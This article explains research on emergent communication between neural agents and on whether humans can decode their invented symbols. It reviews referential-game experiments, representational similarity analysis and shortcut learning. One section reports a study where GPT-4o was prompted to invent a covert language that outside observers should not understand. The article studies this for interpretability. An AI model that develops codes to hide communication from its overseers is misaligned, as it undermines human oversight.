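# Human decoding of symbols invented by neural agents: shared concepts or dataset shortcuts?

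## The games, the symbols and what "shared meaning" could mean

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks learn a task that they can solve only by exchanging signals. The signals have no assigned meanings at the start, and any use they have develops during training. Some researchers hope to learn how language can begin. Others want machines that cooperate with each other, and eventually with people, through a code of their own. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) trace the usual experiment to a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to find it among several.

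Networks trained on such games succeed, often almost perfectly, but it is much harder to say what their symbols refer to. One way to find out is to give people the symbols and count how often they pick the right object. People do better than chance, which may mean that they share a concept with the network, but there are other possible explanations. To see them, we need the details of the game and a more careful account of what sharing a meaning would involve.

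### One round of the game

In a referential game one agent, the sender, sees a target and sends a message, and another agent, the receiver, must pick that target out of several candidates. The agents are neural networks, and "seeing" a picture means receiving it as a list of numbers. A round runs as follows in the version that Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) set up in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*:

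1. The experimenter draws two photographs of different kinds of object and marks one as the target. The other is the distractor.
2. The sender receives both photographs, along with the information which one is the target.
3. The sender emits one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The receiver, which has weights of its own, gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and chooses one.
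5. If the choice is the target, both agents earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

A learning rule then makes the choices that earned a reward more likely. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, including apples and cars. After 50,000 training iterations, the agents found the target in 99% or 100% of test rounds.

The tokens in step 3 are emergent symbols, which are discrete tokens that have no meaning assigned in advance and acquire their use through training on the task. The five steps don't determine what that use will be. In a trained pair of agents, swapping symbols 12 and 80 in both the sender's output and the receiver's input leaves the outcome and reward of every round unchanged, so the reward cannot favour one assignment over the other.

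The agents are free to choose much more than the labels. In this experiment they received each photograph as the output of a network already trained to recognise objects, so they had information about kinds of object. But the reward does not favour that information over any other feature that tells the two pictures apart. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), which uses a standard version of the game with two distractors, describes the symbols as having no prior meaning but being "assumed to obtain meaning" during play. That is reasonable if "meaning" covers any regular use, but it is a much stronger assumption if the symbols are supposed to have meaning in the way the word "dog" does.

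*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the use of symbols depends on the design of the game. The pictures were computer-generated scenes with a single coloured shape in each, and messages could consist of several symbols. With 19 distractors, the agents used 1,068 messages, whose beginnings and endings gave the object's horizontal and vertical position. With one distractor, they used 13 messages that bore almost no relation to the objects' attributes, yet they succeeded just as often, about 93% of the time. When sender and receiver saw the target object in different places, position was no longer useful to signal, and the agents used eight messages that mostly described colour. The paper concludes that objects can be conceptualised in indefinitely many ways and that the codes overfit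 to the particular game.

### Does the sender see the distractor?

Referential games differ in whether the sender sees the distractors, the pictures shown alongside the target, and this matters a great deal for what a symbol can mean. In the 2016 game the sender sees both pictures, but in many others, including the 2018 experiments, it sees only the target. Terms for this difference vary. *ReferentialGym* (2020) calls the game "fully-observable" when the sender sees everything, while *Emergence of Writing Systems Through Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2019) contrasts "distractor aware" with "distractor agnostic" senders. (The 2016 paper also has an "agnostic" sender, but the word there describes the network's architecture, and that sender sees both pictures.) Both versions remain in use. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), for example,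 speaker and listener look at one shared scene.

A sender that sees both pictures can succeed with only two symbols. One could mean "the brighter one" and the other "the darker one", and the receiver will always find the target unless the pictures are equally bright. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) notes that agents in the 2016 game could invent names for the object categories, but might need only two symbols if they compared average pixel intensity instead. Some of the 2016 senders used only two symbols, with 99% success in the standard game.

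These two symbols cannot have been names for two classes of object. Suppose that a sender looks only at the target and uses k symbols equally often, and that the experimenter draws the two candidates independently. The chance that both candidates would receive the same symbol is then 1/k. In those rounds the receiver has to guess, with a 50% chance of success; in all others it finds the target. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% for two symbols, and unequal use of the symbols only lowers it. To reach 99%, the sender has to take the distractor into account. In one game from the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the sender saw only the target. Colours and shapes were balanced, and the agents ended up with five messages, one for each of five colours. The formula gives a ceiling of 90%, and the agents scored 89.9% on new pictures.

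A sender could compare the two pictures on something other than brightness, such as which one looks more like a living thing. That could produce the pattern that Lazaridou and colleagues read as a rough division into living and non-living things. We cannot tell from the number of symbols which of these readings is right. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, favoured low-level comparison after they retrained such agents and had them play with random noise in place of images.

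Comparative symbols are awkward for people to decode because, if they stand for anything, they stand for a relation between two pictures rather than something in one picture alone. The same photograph of a grey horse is "the brighter one" next to a night scene and "the darker one" next to a snowfield.

Hiding the distractor from the sender rules out messages like "the brighter one", but it doesn't force the agents to use concepts. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) uses a game in which the receiver has to find the target in a batch of 128 images. The paper points out that the agents can win easily by turning each image into something like a hash code, a short fingerprint computed from very low-level visual content, perhaps single pixels. Such a code identifies an individual picture without comparing it to another, but it still doesn't depend on whether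 the picture shows a horse.

### A person in the receiver's place

To test whether people can read the symbols, an experimenter replaces the trained receiver with a person. The person gets the sender's symbol and picks one of the candidate items. Decoding accuracy is the share of trials in which the person picks the item the symbol was sent for.

A person given "symbol 43" and two photographs has no basis for choosing between them, so the experimenter must link the symbol to human language or experience. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained their sender to label pictures, which tied each symbol to an English noun, and showed people the noun. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, used symbols that are points in a plane. They showed people a map with eight labelled points and one unlabelled point, whose meaning people could infer from its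 neighbours. One could also show people a few pictures for which the sender emitted the symbol. Each method gives people different help, and an accuracy figure always measures the symbol and the help together.

Chance level is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is one divided by the number of candidates. With two candidates, it is 50%. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 human receivers chose among ten candidates, so chance level was 10%. The senders in that study were models that already knew ordinary language. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) gave their artificial receiver 128 candidates, for a chance level of about 0.8%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing with two candidates, but far better than guessing with 128.

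Difficulty depends on how closely the distractors resemble the target as well as on the number of candidates, and *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) distinguishes four levels of complexity by this resemblance. Someone who has understood only that a symbol has to do with animals will be right every time if one candidate in ten is an animal. If five of the ten are animals, they will be right 20% of the time, which is twice the chance level, and if all ten are, 10%. The choice of distractors can also partly give the target away. When Lazaridou and colleagues, in the 2018 experiments, chose distractors that tend to occur alongside the target in real scenes, agents soon reached up to 40% accuracy with five candidates, where guessing gives 20%. They attributed this to a degenerate strategy of picking at random among the candidates that fit the topic. A score above chance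 therefore shows that the choices were not pure guesses, but not how much of the symbol anybody has understood.

### A symbol for green backgrounds

In an invented example, a collection of photographs contains equal numbers of animals and vehicles. The background is green, usually a meadow, in 95% of the animal photographs, compared with 5% of the vehicle photographs. A sender that sees only the target learns to emit symbol 7 when the background is green and symbol 3 when it is not. People look at a dozen pictures that go with symbol 7, see cows, sheep and horses, and read the symbol as "animal". They read symbol 3 as "vehicle".

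These people now act as receivers, choosing between an animal and a vehicle in each trial. They are right whenever an animal has a green background or a vehicle lacks one, so their decoding accuracy is 95%, even though the sender has no symbol for animals.

"Green background" can describe two different shortcuts. The sender may respond to the proportion of green pixels, which is a low-level shortcut because the use of the symbol depends on pixel statistics or similar features, not on what the image depicts. Or it may respond to meadows, which it recognises under any light. This is a category shortcut because the use of the symbol depends on a coarse or accidental regularity of the dataset (animals stand in meadows) that coincides with a human category in that dataset. A sender with a category shortcut has learned something about the content of pictures, but not the concept that people read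 into its symbol.

| Test image | Is it an animal? | Mostly green pixels? | Does it show a meadow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a green meadow | yes | yes | yes |
| Lorry on a motorway | no | no | no |
| Cow in deep snow | yes | no | no |
| Tractor in a green meadow | no | yes | yes |
| Cow in a meadow scorched brown by drought | yes | no | yes |
| Van in front of a green wall | no | yes | no |

All three rules give the same answer on the first two images, so a test made up only of such images cannot tell the rules apart, however many it contains. The other four are separating items, which are test items on which a human concept and a rival shortcut predict different symbols or choices. Whether an item is separating depends on the rival, since the drought picture separates "animal" from green pixels but not from meadows.

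Real symbols can look a lot like symbol 7. Dessì and colleagues inspected random pictures for the nine symbols that one of their senders used most. One seemed to refer specifically to mammals in the grass, and another perhaps to living things in the grass. The pictures alone do not show whether the sender chose the symbol because of the mammal or the grass.

### Three senses of shared meaning

Philosophers of language distinguish a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the condition that determines whether it applies to any possible thing. The stock example is the pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". If every animal that has one organ also has the other, the two phrases have the same extension, and somebody who only saw lists of the creatures they apply to could not tell the phrases apart. They still differ in intension, because a creature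 with a heart and no kidneys is conceivable, and only the first phrase would apply to it.

With this distinction, "the agent and the person share a meaning" splits into three claims.

- Sense (a): the symbol and the human word pick out the same items in the data tested.
- Sense (b): they also agree on new items, including separating items.
- Sense (c): agent and person represent the items alike internally.

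Two terms share meaning in sense (a) if they have the same extension within one set of pictures. Symbol 7 and "animal" come close to this in the invented collection, and would match fully without the exceptional 5%. They still don't share meaning in sense (b), because a cow in the snow gets symbol 3 and a tractor in a meadow gets symbol 7. Fresh photographs from the same source would not reveal this, since animals stand in meadows just as often there. The new items have to separate animals from meadows. No finite test can establish that two intensions are the same, but every separating item on which agent and person agree rules out some rival interpretation of the symbol.

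Something similar can happen between two machines. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver without ever observing each other's surroundings, sharing only the signal and the reward. They always reached full success, but in some runs the sender would have responded to its own signal differently than the receiver did. This can work because each agent keeps separate records for sending and receiving. Agent A may use a signal for state 1 while agent B uses it for state 2, and each has learned how to respond to the other. When a new partner joined such a pair, the agents could no longer coordinate successfully. The parallel with sense (b) is loose because the test used new partners rather than new items, but here too the disagreement stayed hidden until the conditions changed.

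Sense (c) concerns internal representations, so agreement about which pictures are animals does not settle it. Symbol 7 also fails here if the sender groups its pictures by background while people group them by the creature shown. Even a sender that sorted every conceivable picture into animals and non-animals exactly as people do might represent a cow and a trout as similar and a cow and a bison as very different. Conversely, speakers of two languages may see colours alike but draw the line between "green" and "blue" in different places. Similarity between the two agents does not settle the matter either, since Bouchacourt and Baroni report senders and receivers whose internal representations matched almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of object the pictures showed.

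## What people did when asked to decode agents' symbols

Few experiments have had people act as the receiver. Lazaridou and colleagues gave them nouns, and Tucker and colleagues gave them a map. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues relied on people's knowledge of English in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) let people learn a code by playing with the agents in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*. The scores aren't directly comparable because people had such different help.

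Kondylidis and colleagues observe that most studies of emergent communication do not check whether agents interpret their signals the same way, as long as the agents coordinate. Having a person interpret the signals is one such check, but how much it can show depends on which items people saw and which options they had to choose between.

### An English word for each symbol

Lazaridou and colleagues attached words to symbols through a second training task. About half the time, the sender played the referential game. The rest of the time, it was given a photograph and named the object with one of 100 English nouns. Both tasks used the same internal layer of the network, so what the sender learned about names influenced its choice of symbols. When the target showed one of the 100 named objects, the sender emitted the symbol for the right noun in 47% of 632 test rounds, compared with 1% by chance.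 The symbols as a whole also matched human categories of objects more closely than before.

For the human test, the researchers made the sender's task harder. The sender still trained on the same 100 nouns, but the game now used pictures from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs in which people had described marked regions in their own words. Each round paired two random regions. The agents again learned to communicate perfectly, this time after 15,000 rounds, and used all 100 symbols.

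The researchers then picked three rounds for each symbol in which the trained receiver had found the target. Two symbols had only two such rounds, which left 298 pairs of pictures. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower saw both pictures and the symbol's noun, and chose the picture they thought was most related to the noun. Each pair got ten answers. People chose the sender's target 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A regression that allowed for differences between people and between words showed that this result was very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 16.75).

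Most of the nouns did not name what the pictures showed. Only 25 of the 298 pairs had any of the 100 nouns in the descriptions people had written for ReferItGame. In one round the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people picked the sea. In another it produced "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten picked the land. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, in which the name of one thing stands for something connected with it, as "the crown" stands for the monarch. They conclude that learning names on separate data gave the sender some common ground with people, and that this common ground extended beyond the words' literal meanings.

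The count of 25 comes from matching words, so it would miss a picture of a named object that people had described with a synonym. But the direct matches alone cannot explain the result, because even if people got all 25 right, they were still right on about 65% of the rest.

It is harder to say what the sender and the people had in common. Photographs of dolphins usually contain a lot of water. A network that has learned "dolphin" from such photographs, and has to describe a seascape with one of 100 nouns, may well choose "dolphin" because of the water, whether or not it ever learned to pick out the animal. A person reads the word, thinks of the animal and then of where it lives, and picks the seascape, so the trial counts as a success. Telling these two processes apart would require something like a choice between a picture of a dolphin stranded on a beach and a picture of open water.

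We also can't tell how much the game contributed. A sender trained only to name pictures might also have labeled the sea "dolphin". Lazaridou and colleagues did not ask people to decode such a sender's words, and they attribute the code's readability to the naming task, not the game.

The choice of rounds raises two smaller problems. Dropping the rounds that the receiver got wrong could have inflated the human score, but the agents hardly ever failed, so few rounds can have been dropped. Taking three rounds per symbol probably mattered more, because it gave symbols the sender used constantly the same weight as those it used rarely. The 68% is therefore an average over the vocabulary, and a person playing an ordinary run of rounds with this sender might have scored higher or lower.

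The question was also comparative, since people chose which of two pictures was more related to a word. They could do this without deciding what the symbol meant in general. A comparative question suits a sender that saw both pictures and may have used "dolphin" for whichever was more watery.

Other researchers have interpreted the same result differently. Tucker and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that people can understand agents' tokens. Karten and colleagues cite it to support their claim that agents often do worse with people than with each other, which they take as a sign that the code is still hard to interpret. Both descriptions fit the result, since people scored above the 50% expected from guessing but below the trained receiver's near-perfect score.

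The experiment bears on shared meaning in sense (a), agreement about the items tested. It also provides a little evidence for sense (b), because the game pictures came from a different collection than the pictures used to teach the nouns. That evidence is limited because nobody selected pairs in which a rival reading of a symbol would point to the other picture. The experiment did not measure internal representations, so it provides no evidence about sense (c).

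### A map with one unlabelled point

Tucker and colleagues wanted people to work out what a symbol meant when it had no English label. People can do this if the symbols are visibly related to each other. In most referential games they aren't, because the network represents each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 in a different place for each symbol and 0s everywhere else, so any two symbols are equally different. The agents in this experiment instead learned a position in a plane, called a prototype, for each of their ten symbols.

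The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The speaker saw one picture and sent a point, and the listener had to choose between that picture and one from another class. Random noise shifted the point slightly on the way, so the listener could mistake it for a nearby point.

A correct choice earned a reward of 1, choosing the wrong animal for an animal or the wrong vehicle for a vehicle earned 0.75, and confusing an animal with a vehicle earned nothing. Under noise, this reward favours a map that places the animals close together and the vehicles close together, with a gap between the two groups. Tucker and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simulation of three symbols, two of which the listener could confuse without penalty. The average reward rose from 0.91 to 0.96 when those two symbols shared one position. The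 researchers had therefore written into the reward the division between animals and vehicles that people later found on the maps.

The agents also had help with the classes. They received each picture through a network already trained to sort CIFAR-10 into its ten classes with 95% accuracy. Because agents often fail to learn a code in such games, the researchers added a training signal that pushed the speaker to use a different symbol for each class, but they did not constrain the symbols' positions. The experiment therefore tests whether people can read the arrangement of the symbols, not whether agents discover classes of object by themselves.

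Participants saw a map with eight labelled points in blue and one unlabelled point in red. Two photographs appeared below the map, one from each of the two classes missing from the labels, and participants had to say which photograph the red point referred to.

The experiment used four pairs of missing classes, each with one animal and one vehicle. Suppose the pair is "horse" and "truck". If the red point lies among "cat", "dog" and "deer", the answer must be "horse". The participant doesn't need to know whether the point means "horse", "frog" or just "some animal", because "frog" is never the alternative to "horse".

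After the researchers removed answers given extremely quickly or slowly, 2,093 answers from 253 people remained. Across five pairs of agents, each trained from scratch, people chose correctly 70% of the time on average, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. For comparison, one group used a map that positioned each class based on its English name, using a version of BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. This group scored 66%. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.073).

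The average includes one pair of agents with which people scored 49%, no better than guessing. With the other four pairs, they scored between 70% and 79%. The failed pair never learned to earn a high reward, and its map did not separate animals from vehicles. Tucker and colleagues treat this as an ordinary failure of reinforcement learning and report that, without that pair, the agents' maps clearly outperformed the BERT map (p < 0.0001). Excluding the pair makes sense if the aim is to measure how well people read the maps of agents that play well, but a rule for excluding agents is more convincing when researchers set it before seeing the results.

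The failed pair may be the most informative of the five about shared meaning, because it served as an accidental control. Its map had no gap between animals and vehicles, and people could read nothing from it. This suggests that people relied mostly on the gap to read the other four maps, but we can't be sure, since agents that fail to learn the game may lack every other kind of order too.

A second experiment in the same paper, with people as senders, supports the same conclusion. The agents trained under the same kind of reward, with one animal class and one vehicle class left out, and learned to link pictures to English from 100 examples. People then wrote descriptions of pictures. Using these descriptions, listener agents found the target 70% of the time among familiar classes, but only 56% of the time when choosing between the two classes they had never seen.

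The listeners also worked from plain class names. On unseen classes, they scored 58% with specific names such as "horse" and 60% with only "animal" or "vehicle". On familiar classes, replacing the specific names with these group names lowered their score from 93% to 61%. So the listeners could use finer distinctions among the classes they knew, but a specific name for a new class helped them no more than the group name.

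Tucker and colleagues believe they gave the first demonstration of people understanding novel tokens. The red point was new only to the participants, who had not been told what it meant. The agents in the map experiment had trained on all ten classes.

For these pictures, the points mostly matched the words "animal" and "vehicle", which supports sense (a) at a coarse level. The design also comes closer to testing sense (c) than the experiment with nouns, because people can succeed only if nearby points on the map stand for things that people also find similar. But the map shows how the symbols are arranged, not how the agents represent pictures internally. A trial with cat and dog as the missing classes would have shown whether the similarity was any finer-grained than the two groups in the reward. The photographs did not include animals or vehicles chosen to rule out a rival interpretation,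 as a test of sense (b) would require.

### Messages that carry their own clues

Carmeli and colleagues had people read messages from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts both pictures and text. The model already knew English and invented its codes when prompted, without any training on the game, so its words are not emergent symbols in the strict sense. They are still a useful comparison because we know where people's understanding of them could have come from.

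The pictures were synthetic flags made up of stripes, circles, triangles and the like. GPT-4o saw ten of them and described one, in three ways:

- In the natural condition it used up to five words of ordinary language.
- In the efficient condition it invented a concise language for the flags and sent a single word.
- In the covert condition it invented a language that a partner should understand but an outside observer should not, and sent up to five words.

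The 15 human receivers knew nothing about the invented languages and had to rely on their English to find the flag. Four models, including GPT-4o, did the same task under the same restriction.

| Receiver | Natural | Efficient | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |
| Average of the four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Pixtral | 40% | 24% | 12% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% |

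Carmeli and colleagues conclude that people did about as well as the average model. This is true, but Pixtral, a small model that struggled even with ordinary language, lowered that average considerably. People scored below the average of the other three models in every condition (roughly 93%, 55% and 40%).

The widest gap is between people and GPT-4o, which was reading messages from a copy of itself. Carmeli and colleagues infer that models can develop languages that they interpret better than people do. They suggest that GPT-4o may be better at the task in general, or may be especially good at decoding a sender built like itself. Its 12-point lead in the natural condition must come at least partly from the first explanation, since no invented language was involved. The lead grew to 28 points for the efficient language and 22 for the covert one, which fits the second explanation. But people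 scored 85% in the natural condition, which limited the possible lead there to 15 points, so the leads are not directly comparable.

The efficient messages also had only one word, while the natural ones could have up to five. When two GPT-4o agents played with flags in ordinary language, cutting the limit from five words to one lowered their accuracy from 94% to 78%. Some of the drop in human accuracy from 85% to 43% is therefore probably due to the shorter messages rather than the invented language.

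People could read the covert messages at three times the chance level, probably because parts of the messages still resembled ordinary words. For a flag with yellow ovals in the centre of a light-blue field, GPT-4o wrote "Plo Rond Cen". A reader who hears "round" and "centre" in this can rule out the flags that have nothing round in the middle and guess among the rest.

The efficient languages varied in the same way. "Trihue", which meant three horizontal stripes in different colours, is easier to guess than "Zelto", which meant a yellow background with two blue circles. Words built from English could also mislead. In a game with real flags, "Redcross" meant the Swiss flag, a white cross on red, and a model without the definition looked for a red cross.

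People might have done much better if they had been given the sender's covert vocabulary. When the sender gave it to another GPT-4o agent, the pair reached 98% on flags, compared with 53% for an observer without it. The human scores measure how much an outsider can infer from the form of the words. People and the sender agreed on some flags in sense (a), but the agreement came from a language both already knew. The experiment provides little evidence about senses (b) and (c).

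In *Learning to Draw* (2021), agents learned to play a referential game by sending simple line sketches instead of words. Six people then tried to find the target for 150 sketches each, without feedback. The sketches came from agents trained on five versions of the game. People were better at recognising a sketch's class than at finding the exact picture, even when the agents were trained only to succeed at the game.

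If choosing any picture from the target's class counts as recognising the class, the class score cannot be lower than the exact score, so it is unsurprising that it was higher. Scoring the same answers at both levels is still useful because it gives some indication of how coarse people's understanding was, which Tucker and colleagues' pairs of one animal and one vehicle could not. However, unlike a symbol, a sketch can look like the thing it stands for.

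### Learning a code by using it

In all the experiments so far, people got no feedback and had to rely on concepts they already had. With feedback, they could also succeed by learning new concepts as they go.

People read symbol 7 from the previous section as "animal", although the sender emits it for green backgrounds. With feedback, they learn that a cow in the snow gets a different symbol. After a few such surprises, they may drop "animal" and try "green background", or they may memorise which pictures go with which symbol. Either way, they might eventually predict the sender's choices perfectly. If they had grasped the rule, they would share the meaning of symbol 7 in sense (b), but only because they had adopted the agent's concept. Their success would not show that the agent had the concept "animal".

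People can learn quite arbitrary codes, such as Morse, so good performance after practice shows only that a code is learnable. If people decode it well at the first attempt, that shows it fits knowledge or expectations they already had.

Karten and colleagues studied this kind of learning with a game called Parent and Lost Child. A child and a parent start at random places on a grid. The parent can see only its immediate surroundings, so the child sends it a token to say where it is. A round ends when the parent reaches the child or has taken 20 steps. Two artificial agents had developed the code beforehand, with nine tokens that each stood for a patch of the grid.

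As in Tucker and colleagues' experiment, the tokens were points on a map. Neighbouring points tended to stand for neighbouring patches, and the distance between two tokens accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between their patches. A second group played with one-hot tokens, which have no such order. To make the displays similar, the researchers showed these tokens in the same layout, but they assigned them to patches at random, so only the first group could use the layout as a guide.

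Of 106 people recruited, 76 completed the session and passed an attention check. Each played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. They were not told what the agents' tokens meant. As the parent, a person saw one highlighted token and had to find the child. As the child, a person picked a token to send and then watched a replay of the agent's search.

Teams with the ordered tokens took 12.74 steps on average, compared with 13.64 for teams with the one-hot tokens, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). It came mainly from the rounds in which people were the child, where the averages were 13.09 and 14.54. When people were the parent and had to decode, teams with the ordered tokens had no significant advantage.

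So the order of the tokens helped people send messages, but the experiment does not show that it helped them read messages. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent who gets an unhelpful token keeps exploring, while an agent follows the token. If so, the number of steps is a poor measure of decoding, because a person who misreads the token can still find the child by wandering. Asking people to point to the patch that a token stood for would have given a decoding accuracy to compare with the other experiments.

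The evidence that people learned the code is indirect too. The researchers did not observe a direct improvement in team performance over the rounds, but people did decide faster. Growing familiarity with the screen and the keys could explain some of this speed-up, but not all of it, since among people playing the child it was clearer with the ordered tokens (a correlation of −0.24 between round number and reaction time) than with the one-hot ones (−0.08).

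Karten and colleagues say their results confirm that people can learn to communicate with the agents' tokens, and that they learn faster when the tokens are ordered. The second claim is better supported, at least for sending. For sense (a), the experiment tests whether people and agents come to connect the same tokens with the same places, but only indirectly, through the success of the search. It also touches on sense (c), because people benefited from a layout that reflected distances on the grid.

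Even excellent human scores in this game would not have shown whether agents trained on photographs share our concepts of objects. With photographs, a symbol may follow the pixels and ignore the object. A position on a grid has no such hidden content for a symbol to miss, and everyone understands what it means for two places to be near each other.

A second human experiment in the same paper shows that a human–agent team can succeed without the human decoding anything. People steered a car through a junction among agent-driven cars that they could not see. The agents sent tokens, which the software translated into on-screen warning triangles placed where another car might be. People got through the junction about 80% of the time when the agents sent fewer messages, compared with 75% when the agents sent one at every step. This result concerns how much information people can handle, not whether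 they could have read the tokens.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, went further and let people change the code. Forty-five participants first learned an artificial language in which words such as "watopo" and "pikuku" had been randomly assigned to 15 meanings. They practised by guessing and labelling, then used the words in a referential game, 30 of them in pairs with each other and 15 with a large language model. At the end, each participant labelled 27 meanings, 12 of which were new.

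The unseen meanings help show whether someone has found a system in the language that they can extend, since memorising 15 words doesn't tell them how to express a new meaning. Carmeli and colleagues report that every kind of pair developed a useful vocabulary, and that the conventions were closer to human ones when people played with the model. Here the two players reach any agreement by adjusting to each other. If a person and a model end up using "watopo" alike, this may be full agreement in sense (b), but it doesn't show which concepts the model would have put into a language of its own.

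## Looking inside the agents: noise inputs and image representations

When a person picks the right picture, we learn that the symbol was readable, but not what made the sender choose it. Finding that out requires examining the networks themselves, as Bouchacourt and Baroni did for the agents of the 2016 game. They measured which photographs the agents treated as alike, then replaced the photographs with random numbers to see whether the agents could still play.

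### Comparing similarities between pictures

Each agent converts a photograph into its own list of numbers, called its representation of the photograph. We can't compare the sender's list with the receiver's number by number, because the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by measuring how similar each system's representations are for every pair of items in a shared set, then correlating the two systems' similarities.

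Four hypothetical photographs can illustrate the three steps of the analysis. They show a horse by day, a horse at dusk, a cow at dusk and a lorry by day.

1. For each system, compute how similar the items in every pair are. Four items make six pairs. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
2. Within each system, rank the pairs from most to least similar.
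3. Correlate the two rankings. Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. For six pairs, this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/35.

In the table, "input" stands for the numbers that both agents receive from a network trained to recognise objects. The ranks are in brackets.

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
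| Horse by day, horse at dusk | 0.9 (1) | −0.1 (5) | −0.1 (5) |
| Horse by day, cow at dusk | 0.7 (2) | 0.3 (3) | 0.2 (4) |
| Horse at dusk, cow at dusk | 0.6 (3) | 0.8 (2) | 0.7 (2) |
| Cow at dusk, lorry by day | 0.3 (4) | 0.2 (4) | 0.3 (3) |
| Horse by day, lorry by day | 0.2 (5) | 0.9 (1) | 0.8 (1) |
| Horse at dusk, lorry by day | 0.1 (6) | −0.2 (6) | −0.3 (6) |

Sender and receiver disagree by one rank on two pairs, so Σd² is 2 and their RSA score is 0.94. From input to sender, the two horses drop from first to fifth place and the two daytime pictures rise from fifth to first, so Σd² is 34 and the score is 0.03. The agents rank the pairs almost identically, but their rankings reflect the light in the pictures, while the input's ranking reflects what the pictures show.

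We can't tell from the score that the agents use light as a feature. We know this only because the example has labels. The score also depends on the chosen items, and the same agents might have had a quite different score with four daytime photographs.

Researchers still use the method, sometimes with dissimilarities in place of similarities, which leaves the correlation unchanged. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) used it to measure how differently two agents' vision networks represent the same photographs. When the difference was large, the agents' shared messages became fewer and coarser, and matched one agent's representation of the photographs better than the other's.

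### The agents agree with each other but not with the input

Bouchacourt and Baroni trained the agents 100 times from different random starting points. The recognition network represented each photograph as 4,096 numbers from near its top layer, where such networks are known to encode kinds of object. For the RSA scores they used 4,610 new photographs, which make more than ten million pairs.

They expected the agents to preserve the similarities in the input. Since the input already distinguished kinds of object, the agents could have passed this information along. In that case, the sender's and receiver's representations would have become more similar to each other and to the input during training.

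Only the first half of the prediction held. In the 96 runs in which the agents learned to communicate, sender and receiver had an RSA score of 0.98 with each other, but each scored only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the agents scored 0.39 with each other but stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender, 0.42 for the receiver). Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that the agents had to drift away from the input to establish communication. Four failed runs are a small comparison group, but the drift itself appeared in the 96 successful runs.

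The drift could have a harmless explanation. The agents never had to tell one dog from another, so they may have stopped representing differences between dogs. People also become less sensitive to differences within a category, an effect known as categorical perception. This would lower the RSA score with the input even if the agents had learned good concepts.

Photographs of the same kind of object became less alike in the sender's representations, whereas under that explanation they should have become more alike. In the input, two such photographs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, compared with 0.57 in the sender's representations. For broader classes such as mammals and furniture, the figure fell from 0.61 to 0.30.

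In the largest shifts, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. The similarity between images of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver.

The researchers picked these extreme cases because they had shifted so much, and the averages are less dramatic. On average, photographs of the same kind were still 0.57 standard deviations more alike for the sender than a typical pair. The sender had lost much of the information about kinds of object, but apparently not all of it. Bouchacourt and Baroni write that the representations do not capture conceptual properties. This describes the main tendency, but their averages do not support the stronger claim that the sender kept no information about kinds of object.

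The comparison also uses the output of a recognition network as its yardstick, not people's judgements of similarity. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) makes the related point that studies relying on fixed, pre-trained networks support claims about how a code relates to the input, not about how agents perceive it. A score of 0.33 therefore shows that the agents reorganised what they received, but it is only indirect evidence of how far their concepts are from ours.

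### Playing with noise

If a code depends on the objects in the pictures, it should stop working when there are no objects. The noise test checks this by having trained agents play with random noise in place of images, without further training. Bouchacourt and Baroni drew lists of random numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them to the same length as ordinary inputs. The noise replaced the 4,096 numbers that describe a photograph, so it never passed through the recognition network.

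They tested agents from two games. In the same-image game, sender and receiver see the same two photographs. In the different-image game, the receiver sees other photographs of the same two kinds of object. The sender may see a Chihuahua while the receiver sees a Boston terrier, so the agents cannot succeed by describing details that only one photograph has. Lazaridou and colleagues had designed this game to encourage more general meanings.

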